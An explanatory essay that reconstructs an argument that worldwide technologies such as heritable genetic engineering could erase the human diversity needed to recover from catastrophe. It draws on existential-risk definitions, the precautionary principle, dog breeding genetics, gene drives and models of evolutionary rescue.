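# Global and local catastrophes, and the irreversible loss of human diversity

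## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A local catastrophe strikes one region or group and leaves other populations unharmed, while a global catastrophe strikes all or a large part of humanity. The two differ in size and, less obviously, in what is left for survivors to draw on.

Suppose the farmers of one valley stop resting their fields. They harvest more for some years, but then the soil is exhausted and they go hungry. In the next valley, people still leave part of the land fallow each year. They have grain to sell, and visitors can see what they do differently. The hungry farmers may copy them, or may leave and let them take over the land. Either way, the practice of resting fields survives and spreads. Now suppose every farming people on Earth gives up fallow in the same decade. The soil fails everywhere, no neighbour has grain to spare, and nobody still rests their fields.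 People may yet work out the cause from old books or by experiment, but they have to do so while hungry and without a working example.

For most of history, catastrophes were usually local, according to the economist Robin Hanson in *Our Big Oops*. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world held hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Humanity recovered, though the people whose culture disappeared did not. The worry is that a technology with worldwide reach could make global catastrophes the usual kind, by making people so alike that they all fail together and have no one left to copy.

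### The five steps

Several writers have raised parts of this worry, some about genes and some about cultures. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines these parts.

1. Some technologies can act on the whole human species. One candidate is heritable genetic engineering, which means changing or choosing the genomes of embryos or reproductive cells so that descendants inherit the result. Another is the global information systems that carry the same ideas and advice to people everywhere.
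2. Such technologies can reduce human variety, by making people more alike in their genes, their traits or their cultures.
3. Recovery from past failures often depended on variety that had survived somewhere, such as a few people who could resist a disease or a neighbouring people who lived differently.
4. If the whole species lost that variety, nobody could restore it, or nobody could restore it in time for it to help.
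5. The loss is therefore a risk in its own right, distinct from the risk that a great many people die.

A reader can accept or deny each step separately. In *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, the philosopher Russell Powell (2012) denies step 2 for genes. He considers the common worry that engineering will narrow human variation and so endanger the species, and concludes that the effect on genetic diversity will be negligible. Step 1 could still be true if he is right, since a technology can reach everybody and leave them about as different as before. His conclusion also doesn't apply to culture. Hanson accepts steps 2 and 3 for culture and fears cultural drift, his term for change in a culture's norms that selection no longer corrects. Yet he also expects small, insular, fertile groups such as the Amish to outgrow the dominant world culture within a few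 centuries, which is hard to reconcile with an irreversible loss.

Someone could also reject step 3 by arguing that people recover mostly by working out what went wrong and designing a remedy, without needing a surviving example. A biologist could object to step 4 that mutation keeps producing new genetic variants, and an archivist could object that libraries preserve practices long after the last practitioner has died. Someone could also consistently accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, holding that lost variety matters only because of the deaths it may later cause.

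The conclusion needs all five steps, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the first four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a one-in-four chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). A one-in-four chance of something very bad still deserves attention, but a good case for one step falls far short of a good case for the whole argument.

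### Variation, inheritance and selection

Step 3 depends on the distinction between genotype and phenotype. An organism's genotype is the genetic information it inherits. Its phenotype is everything about it that an observer could in principle record, including its build, body chemistry and behaviour. The phenotype depends on both the genotype and the environment. If two people have identical genes but one went hungry as a child, that person may well end up shorter. Parents do not pass on the effects of childhood hunger in the way they pass on their genes.

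Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the most commonly cited summary of natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. His formulation, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces, has three conditions. First, members of a species vary in form, physiology and behaviour. Second, the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Third, different variants leave different numbers of offspring, in the next generation or in later ones. Lewontin held that evolution by natural selection requires all three conditions and nothing else.

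The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of wolves whose long legs let them make captures that they would otherwise narrowly miss. Some invented numbers show how the process runs. Let 20 wolves in 100 have long legs, let pups take after their parents, and let a long-legged wolf raise 1.5 surviving pups for every one that a short-legged wolf raises. If p is the share of long-legged wolves in one generation, the share in the next is

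1.5p / (1.5p + (1 − p)).

Starting from 20%, the share of long-legged wolves rises to about 27%, then 36%, then 46%, and after four generations they are the majority at 56%. The population has changed because long-legged wolves multiplied faster than the others, not because any individual wolf's legs changed.

If p = 0, the formula gives 0 in every generation, however badly the wolves need longer legs, because selection multiplies variants that already exist. A population with no long-legged wolves has to wait for a mutation to produce one, and it may starve first. A population's standing variation is the set of heritable differences it has before a new threat arrives. If the threat comes on quickly, the population has little else to adapt with. Inheritance matters just as much, because if the long-legged wolves had grown long legs only from a good year's feeding, their pups would not inherit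 them and the share of long-legged wolves would stay the same.

Godfrey-Smith observes that scholars also use summaries of this kind to extend evolutionary thinking to new domains such as cultural change, where copying takes the place of inheritance. The valley farmers farm differently from their neighbours, their children and imitators learn the practice from them, and some practices gain more followers than others. A bad gene variant usually becomes rare because its carriers have fewer surviving children, but farmers can decide to drop a bad practice within a season.

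### Three kinds of diversity

"Human diversity" can refer to three things. Genetic diversity is differences in DNA within a population. One common measure is the average number of positions at which two individuals' DNA differs. Diversity of traits is differences in phenotype, which in people include ways of thinking, such as how they solve problems or how readily they take risks. Cultural diversity is differences between peoples in what their members learn from one another, including languages, customs, norms and institutions.

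These need not rise and fall together. Dog breeding is the standard example, and researchers have measured both in dogs. Drake, Revell and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-cat evolution*, measured the range of forms by recording 47 landmarks on each of 1,810 skulls from dogs, cats and their wild relatives. The variance in skull shape was 0.013 among dogs, 0.0017 among wolves and 0.003 across all the wild species of the dog family. The figure for dogs was close to the 0.015 for the whole order Carnivora, which includes cats and bears as well as dogs.

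The genetic comparison gives the opposite result. Funk and Kidd (2024), in *A Variant-Centric Analysis of Allele Sharing in Dogs and Wolves*, examined about 26.6 million positions where a single letter of DNA varies among dogs and wolves, and counted how many differ on average between two animals. The village dogs in the study are half-wild dogs that live around human settlements in much of the world and belong to no breed.

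| Animals compared | Average number of differing positions |
|---|---|
| Two wolves | 2.35 million |
| Two village dogs | 1.81 million |
| Two dogs of different breeds | 1.70 million |
| Two basset hounds | 1.14 million |
| Two Bernese mountain dogs | 0.99 million |

Two dogs of different breeds differ at about 27% fewer DNA positions than two wolves do, although dog skulls are more than six times as variable as wolf skulls.

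This happens because breeders choose a few animals with a striking feature, breed from those and their descendants, and close the breed to outsiders. A striking feature often depends on very little DNA. *Canine Morphology* (Shearin and Ostrander, 2010) reports that combinations of variants in just three genes account for about 95% of the differences in coat among 108 breeds. One gene governs wiry hair with a moustache and eyebrows, another the length of the hair, and the third its curl. If each breed is uniform for one of two versions of each gene, three genes allow eight kinds of coat. A bichon frise, for example, has the altered version of all three. Breeders could therefore produce a great range of dogs by recombining a few variants with large effects, but because each breed had few founders, it lost much of the variation in the rest of its genome. One consequence, according to *The genetic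 consequences of dog breed formation* (2021), is that a few common variants with large effects now probably account for much of the high risk of certain diseases in particular breeds.

Most of the loss of diversity in dogs is within breeds. Two Bernese mountain dogs differ at roughly 40% fewer positions in their DNA than two dogs of different breeds, and Shearin and Ostrander cite a model in which domestication removed 5% of nucleotide diversity (diversity in the letters of DNA) and breed formation removed 35%. Nataneli, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genotypic and phenotypic consequences of domestication in dogs*, found that modern breeds have more long stretches of DNA inherited identically from both parents, a sign of recent inbreeding, than more ancient breeds do. The loss across breeds is much smaller. Two dogs of different breeds differ at only about 6% fewer positions than two village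 dogs, because different breeds kept different variants. So a species can keep a good deal of its variety even when each group within it is very uniform, provided the groups differ from one another. Evidence that each group is becoming more uniform is therefore not enough to show that the species is.

The comparison with wolves has two weaknesses. The first is that living wolves are not the ancestors of dogs. *Genome Sequencing Highlights the Dynamic Early History of Dogs* presents evidence that wolf numbers also fell sharply soon after the two lineages split, so the ancestral population was more diverse than wolves are today, and dogs have probably lost more diversity than the table shows. The same paper estimates that numbers fell at least sixteenfold at domestication, far more than earlier estimates, which casts some doubt on the figure of 5%. The second weakness is timing. *The emergence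 and diversification of dog morphology* (Evin and colleagues, 2025) examines 643 skulls spanning 50,000 years, dates the first distinctively dog-like skulls to about 11,000 years ago, and finds substantial variety soon afterwards, so Victorian breeders extended a range of forms that already existed. Neither weakness changes the basic finding that dogs became more varied in form and less varied in their DNA.

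Cultural diversity can vary independently of both. If every government adopted one language and one school curriculum, cultural diversity could collapse within two or three generations while people's genes stayed as varied as ever. Conversely, a hundred villages of close cousins may keep a hundred different sets of customs. Anyone who uses the argument must therefore mean the same kind of diversity in all five steps. Evidence that languages are disappearing supports step 2 for culture, and it cannot be combined with a claim that mutation is slow, which supports step 4 for genes.

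### Existential risk, and losses without deaths

Step 5 places the loss of diversity among risks to humanity as a whole. The gravest of these are usually called existential risks, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), specifies *premature* extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains why the qualification matters: humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction alone cannot be what makes an event a catastrophe.

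Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, rather than the biological species. He says that descendants who had changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be a loss, and that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. On his definition, genetic engineering that altered everyone would count as a disaster only if it left people with fewer possibilities than before.

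The second half of the definition requires no deaths. Bostrom's examples include a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to secure its power permanently and then halts progress for good, though everyone may live out a full life under it. Human variety could also disappear without anyone dying early. Suppose one person in ten carries a gene variant with no known use, and doctors everywhere, at the parents' request, edit it out of every embryo. Nobody harms the existing carriers, and they have as many children as anyone else. After a century or so the last carriers have died and the variant is gone, though the population may have grown the whole time. A language can die in the same way, when its speakers bring up their children in another.

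The loss of a gene variant or a language in these ways would not show up in the figures people normally use to judge disasters. Bostrom plots world population over the past century and remarks that even the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on the curve. Such a loss would be an existential catastrophe only if it drastically as well as permanently reduced humanity's potential. Permanently losing the edited-out variant would do almost no harm if no future disease or change of climate would ever have made it useful. But the variant might have been the only defence against a disease that has yet to appear, in which case the harm could be enormous and nobody would know until the disease arrived.

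## What makes a catastrophe global rather than local

Bostrom arrived at his definition of existential risk by sorting risks into a grid. His 2002 version classifies each risk by its scope, the size of the group at risk, and its intensity, how badly each member would suffer. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it. A terminal disaster kills them or permanently cripples them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to.

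| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Even a dark age that covers the whole world counts as endurable in this grid, as long as it passes.

In 2013 Bostrom revised the grid to make duration part of scope. The revised grid extends scope beyond *global* risks to *trans-generational* risks, which affect humanity for many generations, and *pan-generational* risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. He also replaced the two intensities with three grades of severity. Imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, endurable harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin lives, and crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. An existential risk must be at least pan-generational and at least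 crushing.

In the new grid, genocide is local and crushing, while a short-lived global tyranny is global and crushing. The destruction of cultural heritage is endurable but affects multiple generations. By Bostrom's definitions, it is trans-generational if later generations can rebuild what was lost, and pan-generational if they never can. A worldwide loss of human variety, which need not kill anyone at first, would start in much the same part of the grid.

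*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this scheme ranks the annihilation of a people below an existential risk. The chapter quotes Bostrom's remark that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It calls this callous and dangerously close to excusing centuries of mass violence on the grounds that something called humanity survived. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others fear from climate change. The chapter argues that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition, because the perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good.

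Bostrom does not treat genocide as a minor harm. In his definitions, "local" describes how many people a disaster reaches, and genocide belongs to the most severe category. He also writes that an endurable risk need not be acceptable. He says a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the peoples it persecuted. The complaint about priorities is harder to answer. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Anyone who accepts that calculation will nearly always put preventing extinction ahead of preventing genocide.

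Genocide only partly fits the definition. The murder of one people does not usually cut the potential of the whole species drastically, but the victims' language and practical knowledge may be lost to everyone who comes after. The killing is local and crushing, while the loss of what the victims knew can be pan-generational. Bostrom's grid places each example in a single cell, which hides the harm to human variety.

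### Why independence matters as well as size

The number of victims is a poor guide to how well humanity can recover. A disease that killed one person in ten in every country would be global, yet every country would keep most of its people and institutions. A war that killed everyone on one large continent could kill more people but leave the other continents untouched. As with the valley farmers, recovery depends on whether some populations escape, which in turn depends on whether they face separate dangers.

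Suppose there are ten societies, and each has a 0.2 chance of failing in the next century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten adopt the same technology, and that it has a 0.01 chance of ruining all of them together. The chance that all ten fail becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

Suppose ten societies each have an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 10 million. Adding a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of them raises that chance about 100,000-fold, to roughly 1%. Engineers call the failure of many units from one shared cause common-cause failure. The chance that any particular society fails rises only from 20% to 20.8% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), so a historian who counted how often societies failed would hardly notice the change.

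More societies exposed to the technology wouldn't help, since even with a thousand of them the chance of total failure would still be about 0.01. Adding one society that the technology cannot reach, with the usual 0.2 chance of failing for its own reasons, would lower that chance to about 0.002. Three such societies would lower it to about 0.00008.

These figures are invented, and real cases fall between the two extremes. Neighbouring societies share weather and trade, so they were never fully independent. A shared cause also seldom hits everyone equally hard, though a new disease attacking a uniform crop is about the closest real example. But relying on the same thing can still greatly raise the risk of losing all societies while barely changing the risk to each.

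### Spreading harm and ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014) bases a policy rule on a similar distinction between localized harm, which does not spread, and propagating harm, which can become widespread and irreversible. When a pedestrian misjudges the traffic and dies, nobody else dies of the same mistake, and some people may cross more carefully afterwards. In the 2008 financial crash, by contrast, losses spread from firm to firm because the firms had come to depend on one another. Anyone who relied on past data would have missed the danger because the years since the 1980s had been calm.

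Taleb and colleagues argue that oceans, deserts and mountains stop most natural shocks from travelling far. Mass extinctions are the rare exceptions, and one proposed explanation is that gas, ash and dust from an impact or volcanoes crossed those barriers through the air and sea. Human transport has since connected places that used to be separate, as invasive species and fast-moving diseases show.

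For localized harm, they recommend weighing the harm against the benefits, as usual. For harm that could spread to the whole system and end in ruin, they recommend the precautionary principle. Under this principle, nobody should go ahead without near-certainty that the action is safe, and whoever proposes it bears the burden of proof. Ruin here means irreversible harm. A gambler who has lost everything cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet, and an extinct species cannot recover when conditions improve.

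Small risks of ruin add up. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin somewhere in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Taleb and colleagues give one in ten thousand as an example of an individually small risk. Compounding this risk gives a 9.5% chance of ruin after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000, and 99.3% after 50,000. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

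That goes further than the formula does. The formula assumes that every exposure is independent and equally dangerous, and ruin becomes certain only if the exposures never stop. A society that takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk every year faces about a 1% chance of ruin over a century. If people learn from each exposure and halve the risk every time, the total never exceeds two in ten thousand. Still, the formula gives a good reason to judge a policy of taking such risks as a whole, because each one will look acceptable on its own.

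### The step to infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it persists, so harm that lasts forever is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. So if an action has any chance of causing ruin, the usual cost-benefit analysis no longer applies.

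A harm is not infinite in any sense that matters just because it is permanent. A burnt Picasso and an extinct species of beetle are both gone forever, yet Bostrom uses them as examples of imperceptible harm. Taleb and colleagues say they mean the complete destruction of a system, or of "an irreplaceable aspect of a system", but a Picasso is irreplaceable too. To exclude the painting, they would have to count how much people lose as well as how long the loss lasts, which would mean comparing amounts again.

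The future may also be finite. Bostrom assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, which gives at least 10¹⁶ future lives. A planner can multiply that number by the probability of losing those lives and get different expected losses for different probabilities. If the loss is infinite, every probability above zero gives the same infinite expected loss. This matters because no option is free of risk. Refusing a technology may leave people without the one thing that would have stopped a plague. If such a plague could ruin humanity, accepting and refusing the technology both have infinite expected loss, and the argument gives no way to choose between them.

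Taleb and colleagues reply that adding something new to a complex system is usually more dangerous than taking something away. They may be right, but that is a claim about which course is more likely to end in ruin, so the decision again depends on probabilities.

A planner might instead relax the rule so that very small risks don't count. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two natural ways of doing this lead to problems. Suppose the planner ignores very small *differences* in risk. She has a hundred possible steps, each of which brings some benefit and adds one in a million to the risk of catastrophe. She prefers one step to none, two to one, and so on up to a hundred, because each difference is too small to count. But a hundred steps together add one in ten thousand, which is large enough to count, so she also prefers no steps to a hundred,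 which makes her preferences circular.

If she instead ignores any risk below a fixed threshold, she avoids the circle, but many policies whose individual risks fall below the threshold can have a combined risk above it. She would then have to evaluate every policy she will ever consider at once, and nobody can do that.

Stefánsson's proofs rely on some technical conditions, and he leaves open whether a defender of precaution should give up the principle or reject one of the conditions. His results are not aimed at Taleb and colleagues, whose rule avoids the problem by allowing no trade-offs. The drawback of their rule is that the slightest increase in the risk of ruin outweighs any benefit, however large.

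### Whether modified crops are a case of it

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to genetically modified crops but mostly exempt nuclear power. They argue that a reactor accident can do great harm, but that at small scale the harm stays local and scientists have studied it well. Modified crops can cross with wild relatives, and farmers grow them over vast areas. In 2014, almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans in the United States came from modified varieties. Traditional breeders changed plants slowly and in one place at a time, so a bad variety died out before it spread far, whereas engineers can put a new gene into much of the world's harvest within a few years.

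The biological replies are mostly about whether such a plant could spread that far. Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, points out that no crop variety grows everywhere. Breeders have to fit each one to local temperature, day length and soil, which takes many more genes than anyone has seen move between plants. Most plant diseases also need particular conditions, and farmers can use chemicals to hold back an outbreak while breeders develop a resistant variety. These are strong arguments against a single plant taking over the world's fields, but weaker ones against many local varieties that all carry the same inserted gene, which is closer to how companies use the technology.

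In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), the philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue objects that "GMO" isn't a single class of risk. Breeders have produced potatoes lacking one type of starch both by inserting genes and by causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals, but only those with inserted genes are legally GMOs. Ordinary breeding once produced a highly toxic potato called Lenape. Tagliabue wants regulators to assess each new variety on its own traits, however it was produced.

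Taleb and colleagues cite evidence that partly supports him. Their *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* (2014) includes a US National Academy of Sciences ranking of breeding methods by how likely they are to cause unintended genetic effects. Three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering. But the riskiest is mutation breeding, which the usual definition of genetic engineering excludes, and one form of gene transfer between close relatives ranks as safer than crossing them conventionally. They answer that they care more about effects on whole organisms and ecosystems, where the order might differ. On their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues restrict the claim to transgenic organisms, which receive genes by transfer, and call the label "GMO" deceitful.

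They also defend their right to judge the matter without being biologists, writing that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. The statistician Gelman (2015) liked this reply. But the probabilist can work out the odds only because he knows how many pockets the wheel has, and it similarly takes biology to know whether a gene will spread from one field to a continent. In the same response they concede that growing one crop everywhere is a systemic risk even without genetic engineering, and this part of their case holds up best against the replies. The distinction between local and propagating harm is sound, but whoever applies it has to show that the particular thing can propagate.

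### One technology in spreading and local forms

A gene drive is an inherited element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. In the best-known design, the drive sits on one chromosome and cuts the matching chromosome at the same place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. An animal that inherited one copy then has two in the cells that produce its eggs or sperm, so nearly all its offspring inherit the drive.

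Suppose a gene drive always copies itself, the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm. If q is the share of gene copies without the drive, the share in the next generation is q², because a parent can pass on a drive-free copy only if both its copies lack the drive. If one gene copy in a thousand carries the drive at the start, 64% carry it after ten generations and 98% after twelve. Mosquitoes can complete twelve generations in about a year. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive disrupting female fertility wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations.

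Wild populations are less controlled than caged ones, but something comparable has happened in the wild. During the twentieth century, a self-copying piece of DNA called the P element spread through wild fruit flies of the species *Drosophila melanogaster* over most of the world. Stocks that geneticists had collected in earlier decades and kept in bottles still lack it, only because they didn't mate with the wild flies.

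Biologists have also designed drives that should stay local. A daisy-chain drive is split into a chain of elements, such as C, B and A. Element B copies itself only in animals that carry C, and A only in animals that carry B. Nothing copies C, so it passes to half the young like an ordinary gene. As the released animals breed with wild ones, C becomes rare, then B stops spreading, and finally A does too. In a threshold drive, carriers breed well with each other, but their offspring with wild animals do badly. If the two pure types are equally healthy, the drive spreads only where it already makes up more than half the copies of the gene. If a few carriers migrate to the next valley, the drive stays below that level there and dies out. People can also reverse a release by adding enough wild animals.

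The same basic technology can therefore cause a global or a local change, depending on a design choice made before release. Nobody can be sure that a local design will stay local in the wild, since a mutation or an unusually large migration could let it spread. But a regulator can at least ask for a local design and test it on an island before anyone uses it on a continent.

Inheritance spreads genetic changes through the human population very slowly. A perfect gene drive that began as one copy in a single person would take about 34 generations, or roughly 900 years, to reach half of all copies of the gene, even if everyone on Earth had children with partners drawn at random. People choose partners close to home, which would slow the drive further, and geneticists would have centuries to notice and remove it.

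A heritable edit could spread much faster if clinics everywhere offered it, because children would not need to inherit it from their parents. Even then, only newborns would carry it. About 130 million children are born each year into a population of more than eight billion, so if every newborn had the edit from now on, about seven in ten people would still lack it after twenty years. A new habit or a piece of bad advice can spread faster because adults can take it up within days.

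### What can keep harm local

Taleb and colleagues recommend boundaries that stop shocks from spreading, so that people can experiment and fail locally and others can learn from the failure. Bostrom argues that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, because no one would be left to learn from the error. Trial and error may become possible again if only some people adopt a technology at first.

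Staged adoption can keep a catastrophe local only if the technology spreads more slowly than its harm appears. Suppose a technology does damage that appears after twenty years, and 1% of people adopt it at the start. If the number of users doubles every five years, 16% of people are using it when the damage appears, and the rest can still avoid it. If the number doubles every two years, everybody has adopted it within fourteen years, before the damage appears. Slow adoption also fails when the harm needs a trigger. If the loss of a gene variant matters only once a new disease arrives, a careful twenty-year trial before then won't reveal the harm.

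Opt-outs can maintain a permanent reserve of people who live without the technology. Farming offers evidence on how well such reserves work, although the diversity preserved there is in a pest population. Some cotton plants carry a bacterial gene that makes them poisonous to certain insects. Regulators told farmers to plant some ordinary cotton nearby as a refuge, where insects without resistance could survive and breed with the few resistant ones. In Arizona, most farmers complied, and the pink bollworm, a moth, stayed vulnerable through the first decade of use. In India, many farmers planted no refuges, and resistant bollworms appeared within about eight years. Other conditions differed between the two places, but the contrast fits the prediction that refuges slow resistance.

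Crop refuges also show the weakness of leaving the preservation of diversity to individual choice. A farmer who plants a refuge loses part of his own crop to insects, but the whole district benefits. Bostrom expects even a large nation to provide too little existential safety for the same reason, since most of the benefit goes to others. If a genetic edit or a way of working gives people an advantage now, those who refuse it are at a disadvantage, and a reserve that depends on their refusal may disappear even without a ban.

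Isolation has protected some populations from disease. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, and about a fifth of the population died. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa closed the harbours, and nobody there died of the epidemic. In 2020 and 2021 New Zealand and several Pacific island states largely kept COVID-19 out until vaccines were available. Distance helped in both cases, but Western Samoa's deaths show that it was not enough without closing the border. Isolation also leaves a population without immunity to diseases it has never encountered, so if border controls fail later, the result can be a disaster on the scale of Western Samoa's.

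A refuge also has to be out of reach of the particular danger. An island can keep out a virus that arrives by ship, but not ash carried through the air. Bostrom argues that once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster confined to one planet could destroy it. The colonies would protect humanity from an asteroid, but not from a harmful idea that every colony receives by radio, or from a genetic edit that every colony gives its children because they all follow the same medical advice. In the ten-societies calculation, such colonies would count as additional societies exposed to the shared cause.

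A refuge built to save lives may do little to preserve human diversity. People from one city sheltering in a bunker could restart a population after a war, but they would carry only that city's genes and customs. To preserve diversity, a refuge needs people who differ from the rest of humanity in ways that might matter later, and enough of them to sustain those differences. The most isolated peoples alive today, in the Amazon and the Andaman Islands, live outside the world's information systems, but many of these groups number only in the hundreds or fewer, and they carry a small part of human genetic variation. They also have their own purposes, and nobody has asked them to serve as insurance for others.

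## How a population recovers by natural selection

People who differ from the rest of humanity can serve as insurance only if a few survivors can become a growing population before they die out. Biologists have learned a good deal about when this happens, mostly by studying other species.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict how far a trait will shift in one generation with the equation

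R = h²S.

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among the individuals that become parents minus its average in the whole population before selection. The narrow-sense heritability, h², is the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic effects that parents reliably pass on. R, the response, is the offspring's average minus the average in their parents' generation before selection. Biologists also apply the equation to wild populations. *Evolutionary responses to historic drought across the range of scarlet monkeyflower* (2025) starts from it to examine whether a wildflower can adapt as fast as the climate changes.

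Suppose the plants on a hillside can last an average of 20 days without rain. A drought kills many of them, and the survivors average 26 days, so S is 6. If h² is 0.5, R is 3 and the next generation will average 23 days. If h² is 0, R is also 0 and the next generation will average 20 days, even though just as many plants died.

Recovery by natural selection depends on heritable variation in the trait that the threat selects for. The heritability of that trait can be zero even when the plants in a population differ a great deal. For example, they might be clones, some of which happened to grow in deeper soil, or they might vary in hundreds of genes that don't affect how they cope with drought.

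### The race between decline and adaptation

The breeder's equation doesn't include population size, so it can't show whether a population will survive long enough to adapt. Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995), in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, combined the equation with population size. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, credit them with coining the term evolutionary rescue for cases where a population avoids extinction by evolving.

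In their model, the environment changes suddenly, and the average adult then leaves fewer than one surviving offspring. The population shrinks, but the survivors are better suited to the new conditions and pass on part of their advantage. Barfield and Holt, in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, restate the model with two quantities that change each generation. The population size N is multiplied by W, the average number of surviving offspring per adult. The gap d between the average trait and the ideal one is multiplied by

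k = 1 − h²P / (w + P),

where P is the variance of the trait and w measures how far an individual can be from the ideal and still do well. As the gap closes, W rises. If h² is zero, k is 1 and the gap never closes.

A hypothetical example shows how much heritability matters. Suppose the average adult leaves 0.6 surviving offspring just after the change, this number rises towards 1.2 as the gap closes, and P / (w + P) is 0.1.

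| Heritability | Generations of decline | Lowest size, starting from 10,000 | Lowest size, starting from 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 570 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 27 | 39 | 2 |
| 0 | Until extinction | 0 | 0 |

Halving the heritability makes the decline last about twice as long, but the lowest point is about fifteen times lower. Starting size matters because extinction depends on absolute numbers. A population of 570 will probably survive a few bad years, while one of 28 could die out through chance variation in births and deaths. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore set a critical size below which they expected extinction.

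Small populations also tend to lose genetic variation, which slows their adaptation further. When Barfield and Holt made heritability fall as the population shrank, a population that started at 1,000 recovered, while one that started at 700 under the same conditions died out. In a more realistic simulation that tracked individuals, they ran each of 100 starting populations 100 times. About 44% of all runs ended in survival, but one starting population survived in 98% of its runs and another in 3%. The genetic variance present at the start accounted for about half of the differences between populations. Much of a population's chance of rescue is therefore determined before the threat arrives, though luck still matters a good deal.

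### Old variants and new mutations

Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, analyse the simpler case where a single gene variant can save the population. Ordinary individuals decline at a rate r per generation, and carriers of the variant grow at a rate s − r. The variant may already exist at frequency p₀, or mutation may produce it at a rate u per birth while the population declines. If the variant starts out rare, the chance of rescue is roughly

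1 − exp[−2(s − r)(Np₀ + Nu/r)].

Np₀ is the number of copies at the start, and Nu/r is the number that mutation is expected to add before the population dies out. Each copy has only a small chance, about 2(s − r), of founding a lasting line, because a lone carrier may easily die without breeding.

Suppose a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1% per generation, while carriers of a beneficial mutation increase by 1%. If the mutation rate is one in a million, about one new copy will arise during the decline, which gives the population a 2% chance of rescue. If 50 copies already exist when the decline begins, the chance is 64%. A population of a million with no copies at the start would have an 86% chance, because about a hundred would arise during the decline.

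Faster decline leaves less time for mutation. If the population shrank by 10% per generation, mutation would supply only a tenth as many copies. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, so a disease that killed nearly everyone within a year would allow almost no useful new mutations, and recovery would have to depend on standing variation. *Evolutionary rescue*, a 2014 review of theory in conservation and medicine, reports that researchers in both fields think standing variation usually contributes more to rescue than new mutation, but that few have tested this.

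A larger population usually has more copies of any useful variant, and Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, stress that the number of copies matters more than their frequency. However, they found that if the variant was slightly harmful before the environment changed, selection keeps it rare in a large population, while in a very small one it can spread by chance to every member. In their model, populations of intermediate size were sometimes at greater risk than smaller or larger ones. A species made up of many small, separate groups may therefore contain a few that happen to be well prepared, even though most are fragile.

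### A rescue in the wild

Researchers have seen evolutionary rescue many times in microbes but rarely in nature, because they need records of both population size and genetic change. *The potential for evolutionary rescue in an Arctic seashore plant* cites rats that evolved resistance to poison and rabbits that faced biological control. It concludes that the endangered Siberian primrose will probably not adapt fast enough.

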